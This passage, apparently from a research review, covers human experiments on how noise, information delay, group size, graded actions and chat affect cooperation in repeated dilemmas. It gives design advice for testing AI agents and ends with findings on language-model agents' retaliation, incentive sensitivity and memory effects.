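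In another version, each period lasted one second. People can't respond to a signal every 0.15 seconds, so several signals accumulate before each response when periods are that short. In theory, this bundling helps cooperation, and slowing the game should remove that benefit. Cooperation fell by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. But only 42 people played this version, and the data are consistent with a fall of around 10 points.

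### What the failed prediction rules out

The theory describes only what players could achieve with a delayed signal, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium with or without delay, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theory. It shows that people don't reliably find the best equilibrium available to them, so a designer can't use that equilibrium to predict how a change in information will affect behaviour.

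The result also limits how far the explanation for cooperation in continuous time extends. Evdokimov and Rahman point out that delay should still help players who ignore small gains, as in Friedman and Oprea's epsilon-equilibrium, and players who can follow only simple strategies, so neither explains the result. Players who had a live signal and could announce plans earned significantly more than 10 points per period, so they weren't playing a public equilibrium either.

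Much of the harm from delay came at the start of a match. Pairs with delayed signals spent 9 percentage points less of the match in mutual cooperation. Adjusting for the players' first actions reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that people are less willing to cooperate when they must wait longer to learn what kind of partner they have. This is a form of the strategic uncertainty that Calford and Oprea used to explain early market entry.

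With live signals, cooperation was also high near the start of each 15-second block, fell as the block went on, and recovered in the next block, after a short break in which players pressed a button to continue. Players may have cooperated until the line fell too far below its expected path, defected for the rest of the block, and then started afresh. This cycle did not appear with delayed signals.

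### How much noise cooperation can survive

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) varied the amount of noise. Its 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, played a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. After each round, both players saw a number that tended to be higher when they had cooperated. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they earned once they had some experience. Two constant defectors would earn 0% and two constant cooperators 100%.

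| Noise in the signal | Best symmetric public equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.5% |
| Low | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| High | 0% | 46.7% |
| No signal at all | 0% | 27.0% |

Cooperation fell as noise increased, but much more gradually than in theory. Some of the cooperation at high noise did not depend on monitoring. In a comparison group that changed partners every round, players still earned 41.8% of the possible gain, which was not significantly different from the high-noise result.

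Noise made almost no difference in the first match. By the third, players with clear signals had learned to cooperate, while players with poor signals had learned not to. Evdokimov and Rahman similarly found no significant effect of delay in the practice match. A test that gives each AI agent a single match could therefore miss an effect that would appear with experience.

People in the noisy versions mostly cooperated if the latest signal was above a certain level and defected otherwise. Signals from two rounds earlier had no detectable influence. People following this rule cooperate again after one good signal, so it is more forgiving than the permanent punishments in the theory.

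### Leniency and forgiveness

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, tested a different kind of noise, in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. A player who chose to cooperate might therefore defect by accident. Players knew when their own choice had been reversed, but couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The 384 participants played matches that averaged about eight rounds, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one.

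With an error rate of one in eight, two players who always intend to cooperate have an 88% chance of at least one accidental defection in eight rounds. A player who punishes every defection will therefore probably punish a partner who meant to cooperate. The chance that either player defects by accident twice in a row is only 18%, so waiting for a second consecutive defection prevents most wrongful punishments.

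People were slower to punish when the game included errors. In the versions where theory allows cooperation, players cooperated in 63–77% of rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more forgiving, meaning that they returned to cooperation after punishing. After cooperation had broken down, players who had started out cooperating returned to it in 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors. Popular strategies included "tit-for-two-tats", which punishes only after two defections in a row, and versions of the grim trigger that tolerate one or two rounds of defection.

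Leniency worked well enough that a small amount of noise did not visibly reduce cooperation. With the most favourable payoffs, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of one in 16, and 59% with an error rate of one in eight. FORRT lists one replication of this study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues.

Leniency is risky because others can exploit it. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation never defects twice in a row on purpose, so a partner who plays tit-for-two-tats will rarely retaliate. Fudenberg and colleagues included the alternating strategy in their analysis for that reason.

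Clearer evidence can make people less lenient. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, had students at the University of Konstanz play with signals that were wrong 20% of the time. After each round, both players saw a signal about each player's action. In one version, the computer drew the two signals independently. In the other, the signals always matched if the players had chosen the same action, so a cooperator who saw two different signals knew that the partner had defected. In theory, players could sustain cooperation in the second version but not quite in the first.

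Overall, people cooperated 78% of the time with the informative signals and 79% with the independent ones, but they reacted very differently to a bad signal about their partner. When cooperating players saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, they cooperated in the next round only 33% of the time with the informative signals, compared with 79% with the independent ones. Bao and colleagues estimate that about 40% of players with informative signals defected permanently once the signals differed, while about three quarters of those with independent signals always cooperated. Cooperation also fell faster within a match with the informative signals, by 19 percentage points over five rounds compared with 9.

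All the players in this experiment could chat before each match, which may explain why they were so lenient with the independent signals. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), an earlier study by two members of the same team, also found high cooperation in the first round after a chat, followed by a steady decline.

### When information is exact but late

Without noise, players gain nothing by collecting several signals before they act, so a delay in exact information only adds to the reaction lag. The cutoff formula from earlier gives an idea of how much this could matter. In a 60-second match with x at 18 and y at 4, people who react in 0.6 seconds have a lag of 0.01, measured as a fraction of the match. If each player learns of the other's actions five seconds late, the lag rises to 0.093 and the predicted median mutual cooperation rate falls from 96%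 to 60%.

That prediction is an extrapolation, since Friedman and Oprea did not delay information separately. In 1999, Timothy Cason and Feisal Khan did, comparing immediate reports of contributions with delayed but exact ones in a repeated public-goods game. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, contributions did not differ significantly. But this was a different game, played in rounds, so the result doesn't show that delay would be harmless in continuous time.

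Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment with language models also used exact information, but it delayed actions and information together, so the results can't show which delay mattered.

### Limits on changing a strategy

A player who sees a partner's action clearly may still be unable to respond freely because of an earlier commitment. Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018), in *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, studied this with 288 students in Maastricht. Before each match, players chose a first action and programmed a response to each of the partner's four possible actions. Some could not change this program during the match, some could pay a small fee to change it at any time, and others could change it only if the partner agreed. Everyone could pay a larger fee to override the program for a single round.

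The players played one of two games. Full cooperation had the same payoff in both games, as did the selfish equilibrium. In the first game, which resembles competition over output, the best reply to a cooperative partner is to compete very hard. In the second, which resembles competition over prices, the best reply is to undercut the partner slightly. The table shows how often players chose full cooperation in the first round of the last four matches.

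| Game | No changes | Changes if partner agrees | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 35.2% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Price | 19.6% | 14.6% | 43.5% |

Letting players change their programs had no effect in the output game but more than doubled first-round cooperation in the price game. Players changed their programs after fewer than 4% of rounds. Embrey, Mengel and Peeters think that players feared ending up with a cooperative program against an uncooperative partner, and that this fear mattered more in the price game. A player who can change programs risks less by starting with a cooperative one.

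Designers face the same choice when testing AI agents, since they can ask a language model to write a complete strategy before the match or to choose an action every round. If AI agents respond to commitment as people did, which is not certain, these two methods could rank games differently. In Maastricht, the output game looked more cooperative when programs were fixed, and the price game looked more cooperative when players could change them. A reinforcement-learning agent that has stopped learning always follows a fixed policy, however often it acts.

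### Noise and delay in a test

A test of AI agents should vary three things separately: noise (how often the signal is wrong), information delay (how long an action stays hidden) and action delay (how long a decision takes to have an effect, or how long an agent must keep it). Two settings for each give eight versions of the game. Testing all eight can reveal interactions that would be missed by changing one thing at a time from a noiseless baseline, though it takes more effort. In theory, for example, a delay that hurts cooperation when signals are exact can help when they are noisy.

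Delays also come in different forms. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, signals arrived together at the end of a block, so the first was delayed by 15 seconds and the last hardly at all. If signals instead arrive separately, each five seconds late, agents get no benefit from bundling. Delays in acting also differ. An agent whose decisions take effect five seconds late can still make a new decision every second, unlike one that must keep each action for five seconds.

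Designers who want to study monitoring alone should add errors only to what the agents see and leave the actions unchanged. When the computer reverses actions, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, the noise also changes the payoffs and makes cooperation less valuable. With their most favourable payoffs, an error rate of one in eight lowered the expected earnings of two cooperators from 6 points per round to 5.25.

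Earnings can also reveal what the signal is meant to hide. An agent that sees it earned nothing in a round can work out that its partner defected. Evdokimov and Rahman avoided this by hiding all earnings until the end of the session, and Aoyagi and Fréchette hid them until the end of each match. In Bao and colleagues' game, earnings depended on the player's own action and the signal about the partner, so they revealed nothing new. A language-model test that includes a running score in the prompt needs a similar precaution.

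Slow agents may bundle signals without anyone intending it. If a noisy signal arrives every 0.15 seconds and an agent takes 7.5 seconds to answer, it receives about 50 new signals before its next decision. It might then look more patient than a fast agent, even if both would respond to the same evidence the same way. Pausing the game and giving each agent the same number of signals per decision would distinguish patience from slowness.

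The cooperation rate isn't enough to evaluate behaviour under noise. The two groups in Konstanz had almost identical rates, although one group was far quicker to punish. The software knows what each agent really did, so a researcher can also calculate three other measures:

- **Wrongful punishment:** how often an agent defects after a bad signal about a partner that was in fact cooperating.
- **Missed defection:** how often an agent fails to respond to a real defection within a set time.
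- **Recovery:** how often a pair returns to mutual cooperation after a false signal has disrupted it, and how long this takes.

An agent that always cooperates never punishes anyone wrongly, so the first measure means little without the second. A reasonable response also depends on the mix of partners. Suppose signals are wrong 20% of the time, and 90% of partners always cooperate while the rest always defect. After one bad signal, the chance that the partner is a defector is 31%. After two in a row, it is 64%. If half of all partners are defectors, one bad signal raises the chance to 80%. Punishing after one bad signal would be hasty in the first population but sensible in the second.

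Scripted partners make these measures easier to interpret because the researcher controls what the partner does.

| Scripted partner | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | How often the agent punishes an innocent partner |
| Cooperates, then defects for good | How many signals the agent needs before it responds |
| Defects once, then cooperates | Whether the agent forgives, and how soon |
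| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Whether others can exploit the agent's leniency |

Matches between two real agents are still necessary, because one agent may punish the other over a false signal and provoke it to retaliate. Both may then keep defecting even though neither meant to start. To trace such a breakdown, the researcher needs a record of each agent's true actions and every signal it saw.

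## Choosing group size, range of actions and communication

Nearly all the experiments described so far involved two players, and most gave them only two actions. In such a match, a defection is easy to recognise and only one person has to respond to it. Many AI tests use larger groups or finer choices, and Huynh and colleagues' test had both. When economists made similar changes in experiments with people, quick reactions alone no longer sustained cooperation, but quick reactions combined with free conversation often did.

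### Four people with sliders

In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* (2014), Oprea, Charness and Friedman put students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, into groups of four for a single ten-minute match. Each player had 25 tokens and used a slider to divide them between a private account and a group account. Each token in the private account earned its owner 1 point, while each token in the group account earned all four members 0.3 points each.

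Oprea and colleagues chose the payoffs to make cooperation difficult. Each player earns 25 points if nobody contributes and 30 if everyone contributes everything. A lone free rider earns 47.5, while the other three players earn 22.5 each.

Some groups played in continuous time and others in ten one-minute steps. With each type of timing, members of some groups could also type messages to each other throughout the match. The table shows the average results for the groups in each version.

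| Version | Groups | Mean contribution, share of maximum | How often players contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no chat | 5 | 17% | 2% |
| Continuous, no chat | 5 | 29% | 10% |
| Ten steps, chat | 5 | 48% | 24% |
| Continuous, chat | 6 | 75% | 67% |

Without chat, the difference between continuous time and the grid was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and contributions declined during the match under both. By contrast, Friedman and Oprea found a median of about 90% mutual cooperation in pairs.

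Oprea and colleagues blame a failure to coordinate. In a pair, a player who cooperates needs only one partner to respond. In this game, even three contributors out of four are too few, because each of them earns 22.5 points, less than the 25 they would earn if nobody contributed. Contributing therefore leaves players better off only if all four do it at roughly the same time.

A player can still invite the others to contribute by moving the slider to the maximum for three seconds and then back to zero, which loses less than 0.1 points, but it can be hard for the others to know what the move means. Pairs in the prisoner's dilemma used brief switches of this kind as invitations and threats, which could only be aimed at the one other player. In a group of four, each of the others may take the move as a request, assume that it is someone else's turn, or wait to see who responds first.

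The slider movements fit this diagnosis. In continuous time, players without chat moved their sliders back and forth a great deal, and chat cut total movement by about three quarters. On the grid, chat more than doubled total movement. Players without chat had mostly settled on contributing little, and chat disrupted that pattern but didn't reliably lead to full contribution.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in cooperation from pairs to groups of four comes from group size. Oprea and colleagues' groups also had graded actions and different payoffs, and played one match instead of 32.

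### Why chat helped more in continuous time

Three of the six continuous-time groups with chat agreed early that all four members would contribute everything. They averaged 80%, 92% and 93% of the maximum over the match. A fourth group reached 97% without any agreement, exchanging messages such as "Team players".

These groups could repair a breach quickly. In one, three members stopped contributing just before the three-minute mark, and cajoling brought them back within about 20 seconds. Repairs took much longer on the grid. In one group, three members agreed to contribute everything at the end of the first minute, but the fourth had said nothing and contributed little. The others berated that player, who contributed a lot at the end of the second minute. By then two of the others had given up, and the group never recovered.

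Oprea and colleagues' explanation is that chat removes the ambiguity and continuous time makes promises somewhat enforceable. Members can see at once whether someone has broken an agreement and respond within seconds. On the grid, they may wait a minute to discover the breach and another minute to see whether a complaint worked.

Chat raised the mean contribution by about 46 percentage points in continuous time and 31 on the grid. The difference between those two effects is only suggestive, because it rests on 21 groups and is not statistically significant in the most conservative analysis. Three of the five grid groups with chat were also contributing fully by the last minute, so chat may work as well in rounds but take longer.

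Simple messages had much less effect. In another 11 groups, players could only click buttons for the other players' colours and for "go left", "go right", "stay still" and "ok". Mean contributions were 41% in continuous time and 33% on the grid, neither significantly different from the results without messages. Players could use the buttons to make requests, but four people would have found it hard to negotiate an agreement with them.

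Free chat also let groups agree on more complicated schemes. The most successful grid group took turns, with three members contributing while the fourth kept everything. Over a full cycle, this scheme earns each player an average of 28.75 points and achieves three quarters of the possible gain from cooperation. Yet the group's mutual cooperation rate during the rotation would be zero, because the four members never all contributed at once.

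### Larger groups with the same incentives

Adding players to a public-goods game usually changes the incentives too. If each contributed token returns 0.3 points to every member, it earns a group of ten 3 points in total but a pair only 0.6, so contributing is wasteful for the pair. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) avoided this in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* by paying each player 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, whatever the group size. Otherwise, a player's payoff depended on the share of the other members who cooperated.

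At the University of Düsseldorf, 142 participants each played 21 matches in continuous time. Each match ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Before each match, the software divided everyone in the session into new groups of two, three, four, six or nine. The screen showed what share of the group was cooperating, but not who had defected.

In the sessions with two actions, cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% of the time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more with practice, and their rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven matches than in the first seven. Groups of four or more didn't improve. Their members rarely or never all cooperated at once, and most of their initial cooperation was gone within a minute.

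The experiment used three sets of payoffs. The last column shows how much each extra member lowered cooperation, as estimated from Martínez-Martínez and Normann's regression for the 11th match.

| Payoffs | Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | Change in cooperation per extra member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 6 | −6 points |
| Defensive | 18 | 2 | −5 points |
| Offensive | 22 | 6 | −4 points |

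Group size had the largest effect with the neutral payoffs, where cooperation was highest to begin with. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report no significant effect of group size with the offensive payoffs. But their model lets the effect grow with experience, so that test applies only to a hypothetical match before the first one. Average cooperation fell with every increase in group size under all three sets of payoffs.

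With the defensive payoffs, the pairs cooperated 65.5% of the time on average, close to the 66.9% for Bigoni and colleagues' players in Bologna, who had equivalent payoffs and matches of the same expected length. Spending most of the session in larger, less cooperative groups seems to have reduced cooperation in pairs only slightly, if at all.

### Why more partners means more risk

For a group that already cooperates, the grim trigger is as strong a deterrent with nine members as with two, because the payoffs are the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty instead. Suppose each player chooses between a grim trigger and constant defection, and that each partner picks the grim trigger with probability p. In a group of N players with the neutral payoffs, the grim trigger is the better choice if

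p^(N − 1) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,

where δ is the chance that the match continues for another step. The left side is the chance that every partner cooperates. If players react in one second and matches last 60 seconds on average, the right side is about 1/59. A player in a pair then needs only a 2% chance that the partner will cooperate. The required chance for each partner rises to 13% in a group of three, 26% in a group of four, 44% in a group of six and 60% in a group of nine.

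This calculation assumes that a single defector ends all cooperation, which is too pessimistic for these payoffs. In a group of nine with one free rider, the eight cooperators would still earn 13 points each, compared with 10 if everyone defected. They could tolerate the free rider, but that would give each of them a reason to defect too.

Punishment is also weaker in a large group. With the neutral payoffs, a player gains 4 points by defecting. In a pair, the partner can take away 8 points by defecting in return. In a group of nine, each member who retaliates takes away only 1 point, so at least five of the other eight must retaliate to make the defection unprofitable. Reacting within half a second therefore doesn't help much unless others react at the same time. Retaliation also takes as many points from members who kept cooperating as from the one who defected first.

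### Why small cuts are hard to answer

In half of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's sessions, players had a slider that ran from full defection to full cooperation. Cooperation was much lower in these sessions, even though the slider let players begin with a little cooperation and add more as others matched it. Their regression implies a gap of about 25 percentage points for pairs with the neutral payoffs midway through a session. The gap is close to zero for groups of nine, which cooperated little even without the slider. Only a few pairs with the slider came close to full mutual cooperation.

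The payoffs suggest why small steps didn't help. Let a be a player's own level of cooperation and b the partner's, each between 0 and 1. With the neutral payoffs, the player earns

10 + 8b − 4a.

A player who raises *a* by 0.1 gives up 0.4 points and receives 0.8 if the partner does the same. A player who raises it from 0 to 1 gives up 4 points and receives 8 if the partner follows. Smaller steps reduce the amount at stake but leave the ratio of gain to loss unchanged, so a player who doubts that the partner will follow has as little reason to take a small step as a large one. In Düsseldorf, too few players were willing to go first.

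A slider also makes defection harder to deal with. Suppose two players are cooperating fully, for 14 points each, and one drops to 0.9. That player now earns 14.4 and the partner 13.2. The partner has three possible responses, and none is very good:

- **Ignoring the cut** costs 0.8 points for as long as it lasts and may invite another.
- **Defecting completely** is likely to bring both players down to 10, a much greater loss than the cut itself.
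- **Matching the cut** leaves both at 13.6, but the first player may see it as a new provocation and cut again. Ten rounds of this end in mutual defection.

The meaning of a small cut is also unclear. The player's hand may have slipped, or the player may be testing the partner, retaliating, or aiming for a split they think is fairer. A full defection leaves the partner with 6 points, so the partner has little doubt about what has happened. In a group of nine, if one member cuts by a tenth, the average level among each other member's eight partners falls by just over one percentage point, which is easy to miss. This account of small cuts is an inference from the payoffs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe the result as an escalation of conflict, but they didn't test how players interpreted each other's moves.

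The size of the effect is not settled. Only three sessions used each range of actions, and all the two-action sessions came first, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an earlier public-goods experiment, played in rounds, that compared two contribution levels with ten. Groups of four cooperated somewhat more with two levels, but only in the first few rounds, and pairs showed no difference.

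Graded actions may delay cooperation rather than prevent it, at least in pairs. In Friedman, Huck and colleagues' 1,200-round market game, which also used graded actions, pairs learned to cooperate after hundreds of rounds.

Small steps may also work better if players can't take them back. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) studied small, binding contributions, which limit how far ahead of the others any player has to go. According to Oprea and colleagues, this form of commitment raised final contributions in a real-time public-goods game.

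### When it is enough to watch

If the problem in groups is coordination, letting players see everyone's actions live might solve it in games where nobody is tempted to defect. Economists test this with the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest contribution limits what the group earns. Nobody gains by doing less than the others, so the game isn't a social dilemma, and players hold back only because they fear that someone else will.

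In Deck and Nikiforakis's *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (2012), groups of six chose effort levels from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 25 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Everyone earned $1.65 if all chose 7 and $0.75 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.15.

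The groups played ten rounds of 60 seconds. Players could change their effort throughout a round, but only the final choice counted. After each round, all players saw everyone's final choice. The three versions differed in whose choices players could watch live. In the middle version, the players formed a circle and each saw the choices of two neighbours.

| Players watched live | Lowest effort, average of last five rounds | Groups that reached the best outcome | Average earnings (maximum $16.50) |
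|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3 | 5 of 10 | $8.59 |
| Two neighbours | 4.0 | 4 of 10 | $10.00 |
| Everyone | 5.7 | 8 of 10 | $12.37 |

Most groups reached high effort when members could watch everyone. When members could watch only their two neighbours, neither effort nor earnings differed significantly from those of groups whose members could watch nobody. A neighbour's high effort might mean that everyone in the circle was at 7, or that the neighbour was trying to encourage someone further round who was still at 1.

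This uncertainty led to panics. In one circle, all six players had reached an effort of 7 when one reduced effort with three seconds left. Both neighbours reacted, then their neighbours did, and by the end of the round four players had fallen to 1. In the second half of the experiment, eight of the ten circles had at least one player who cut effort in the last ten seconds even though everyone that player could see was cooperating. This happened in only two of the ten groups with a full view.

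In another minimum-effort experiment, continuous time alone did not significantly increase cooperation over discrete time, even though people could switch effort freely during each 60-second period. Showing every member's effort, instead of only the group's lowest, raised average effort in continuous time but not in discrete time. Players who saw only the lowest effort rarely raised their own effort together, which was necessary to raise the minimum.

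A live view of the whole group can be enough for players to coordinate when their interests coincide, though two of Deck and Nikiforakis's ten groups still failed. A full live view wasn't enough for cooperation in Oprea and colleagues' game, where players could earn more by free riding.

### Talking and fining in a shared-resource game

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010) reports the human experiments closest to the spatial games used for AI agents. More than 400 students at Arizona State University and Indiana University harvested a shared resource in real time. As in the orchard game Commons Harvest, players cooperated through many small acts of restraint rather than one choice.

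Some versions of the game let players fine each other, and some let them communicate. Communication improved the harvest, but fines alone did not. The result for fines is surprising because earlier experiments with simpler games had often found that people contribute more when others can pay to punish them. One plausible reason is that a player who is fined in a spatial game may not know what to change, since the fine could be for harvesting too fast, harvesting in the wrong place or coming too close to someone else's patch. Players who can talk can explain the complaint and agree on a rule.

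Some AI environments, such as Gathering with its beam, let agents punish each other but not talk. We can infer from the human result, if it carries over, that these agents might cooperate less than they would with a shared language, and that the beam would not substitute for a communication channel.

### Groups, actions and channels in a test

A high score in pairs cannot be used to predict how agents will behave in larger groups. In Düsseldorf, people learned to cooperate in groups of two and three but not in groups of four, so a test should include groups of at most three and groups of at least four. Cooperation among AI agents may fail at a different size, particularly if they are copies of one model and know it. The designer should keep the four main payoffs constant as the group grows, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann did. Otherwise, a change in cooperation could be due to different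 incentives rather than group size.

The mutual cooperation rate is also harder to interpret in larger groups. If each player independently cooperates 90% of the time, all players cooperate at once 81% of the time in a pair but only 39% in a group of nine. A rotation scheme such as the one in Oprea and colleagues' experiment has a mutual cooperation rate of zero even though it works well. Researchers should therefore also report each agent's own cooperation rate and the share of the possible gain that the group achieved. When they test for differences, they should treat each group as one observation, because members of a group influence each other.

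Binary and graded actions need separate tests with the same payoffs at the two extremes. An average of 50% on a slider can mean that both players choose the midpoint, or that one cooperates fully while the other doesn't cooperate at all. With the neutral payoffs, total earnings are the same in both cases, so only the players' individual levels distinguish them. To test how an agent responds to cuts in cooperation, a researcher can script a partner that cooperates fully, then lowers its level by a tenth, by half or to zero, and record whether the agent ignores the cut, matches it or makes a larger one. Language-model agents can read exact numbers from a prompt, so they may notice small cuts that people miss, but they still have to interpret what those cuts mean.

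Experiments should vary communication as a separate factor. Among people, chat changed cooperation more than continuous time did, and it nearly tripled cooperation in the noisy market game described earlier. A basic design tests each of two timing schemes with no messages and with free chat. Adding a condition with a few fixed messages would show whether agents need to negotiate or only to signal. The designer also has to decide whether agents can talk before the match or during it, whether everyone sees every message, and whether the clock runs while an agent writes. Letting the clock run would add to the agent's reaction lag.

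Researchers should save the messages and code them for proposals, acceptances and broken promises. In Oprea and colleagues' continuous-time groups, agreements among all four members mostly held, while agreements among three usually collapsed. If a group fails to cooperate, researchers can use the messages to tell whether the AI agents never reached an agreement or reached one and broke it.

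## Which human findings hold for language-model agents

People cooperate more when they can react faster. Only one published experiment appears to have tested this for language models in a social dilemma. No study appears to have varied the number of steps in a match, or delayed the models' information without also delaying their actions. This lack of timing experiments is the main gap in the evidence. Studies that keep timing fixed still provide evidence about the explanations for human cooperation, such as quick retaliation and kept promises.

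### The one experiment on reaction lag

In the experiment by Nishimoto and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both cooperated less at moderate delays, then partly recovered at the longest. With the same payoffs, the cutoff formula predicts that people would cooperate steadily less as the delay grows, from 94% of the 60-second match with no delay to 65% with a 5-second delay, 35% with 10 seconds, 6% with 15 and none with 20.

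The models also failed differently from people, who mostly end up in mutual defection when they have long reaction lags. The models' rate of mutual defection hardly changed with the delay. Instead, one agent exploited the other more often at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and less often at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that these agents, whose prompts made them highly agreeable, retaliated but soon returned to cooperation. Slow retaliation would then leave time for fewer rounds of tit for tat.

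The short match may explain much of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at 20 seconds, the partner's retaliation at about 40, and the next response only as the match ends. The researchers also measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds. With the longest delay, agents chose those actions at least 20 seconds before the end, and any defection they chose later came too late to count. The experiment shows that delay can change how models cooperate, but not that cooperation would recover in a longer match.

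### Whether defection pays, and how much

People cooperate less when the gain from defecting is larger. Language models clearly respond to large changes in the rules of a game, but there is much less evidence that they respond to the size of that gain.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language-model agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four social dilemmas with different rules added. In the table, 0% is what agents would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which agents that earned more became more common.

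| Version | What it adds | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, short record | A new partner each round, whose past actions are visible | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the actions of the partner's past partners | 23% | not tested |
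| Mediation | A third party that plays for anyone who delegates, by published rules | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on players' actions | 80% | 100% |

Nearly all the agents defected in one-shot play, and repetition greatly increased cooperation. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 80% or 90% made little difference. This is a weak test of whether agents respond to that chance, because a grim trigger strategy can sustain cooperation with these payoffs whenever the chance is at least 50%. Still, people tend to cooperate more as the chance rises.

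In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. The models, which came from five open families, cooperated slightly less when they kept the same partner.

Huynh and colleagues ran the most direct test of sensitivity to incentives, using 3,950 games with five models. In their game, six players must fill a shared pool or risk losing their savings. Filling the pool equally leaves each player with 20 of their 40 units. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 36 units when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. A group therefore does best if nobody contributes when the risk is below 50%, and if each player contributes 20 units when it is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people filled the pool in half of their games at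 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues call such a flat pattern a default. A strong dislike of risk could explain contributing at 10% risk, but not at zero.

The original prompt gave players no goal. Another version used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

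| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. A lack of understanding doesn't fully explain this, because when asked separately which strategy earned more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each risk level but still contributed the same amounts.

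The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. In games with five scripted partners who always contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half for a player who always made the most profitable choice. But some responses to partners made little sense. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners gave nothing, even though the group could not then reach its target.

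*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more favourable account of models' strategic ability. In its prisoner's dilemma tournaments, models were competitive with classic strategies and adapted to how their opponents played. But its evidence that models reason comes partly from their written explanations, and Huynh and colleagues found that a model's answers about a game can differ from how it plays.

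### Retaliation and long memories

Some models retaliate reliably. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each person played seven matches, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89% of matches and rarely defected first. Without chat, it almost always retaliated when a person defected, for 2.4 rounds on average. In about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the match ended. People punished less often and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. Matches averaged just over four rounds, so punishing until the end might mean only two or three rounds.

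Other models also stop cooperating with a defector. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three models always cooperated with one another over 50 rounds when they answered without reasoning first. All three defected when paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected.

Retaliation can become a problem if a model keeps responding to old defections. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds seven open models could see. Two or three copies of the same model played matches of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers ran each setting three times. The table shows cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma and, in the last two columns, in a public-goods game.

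| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Five other models | GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | Llama-3.3-70B, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3–54% | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 17% | 94% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 40 | 12% | 91% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

Across four games, a longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The record's contents mattered more than its length. In one of the games, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially. Written reasoning often made the drop in cooperation worse. In one game with 80 rounds shown, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision, but 7% of the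 time when it reasoned first.

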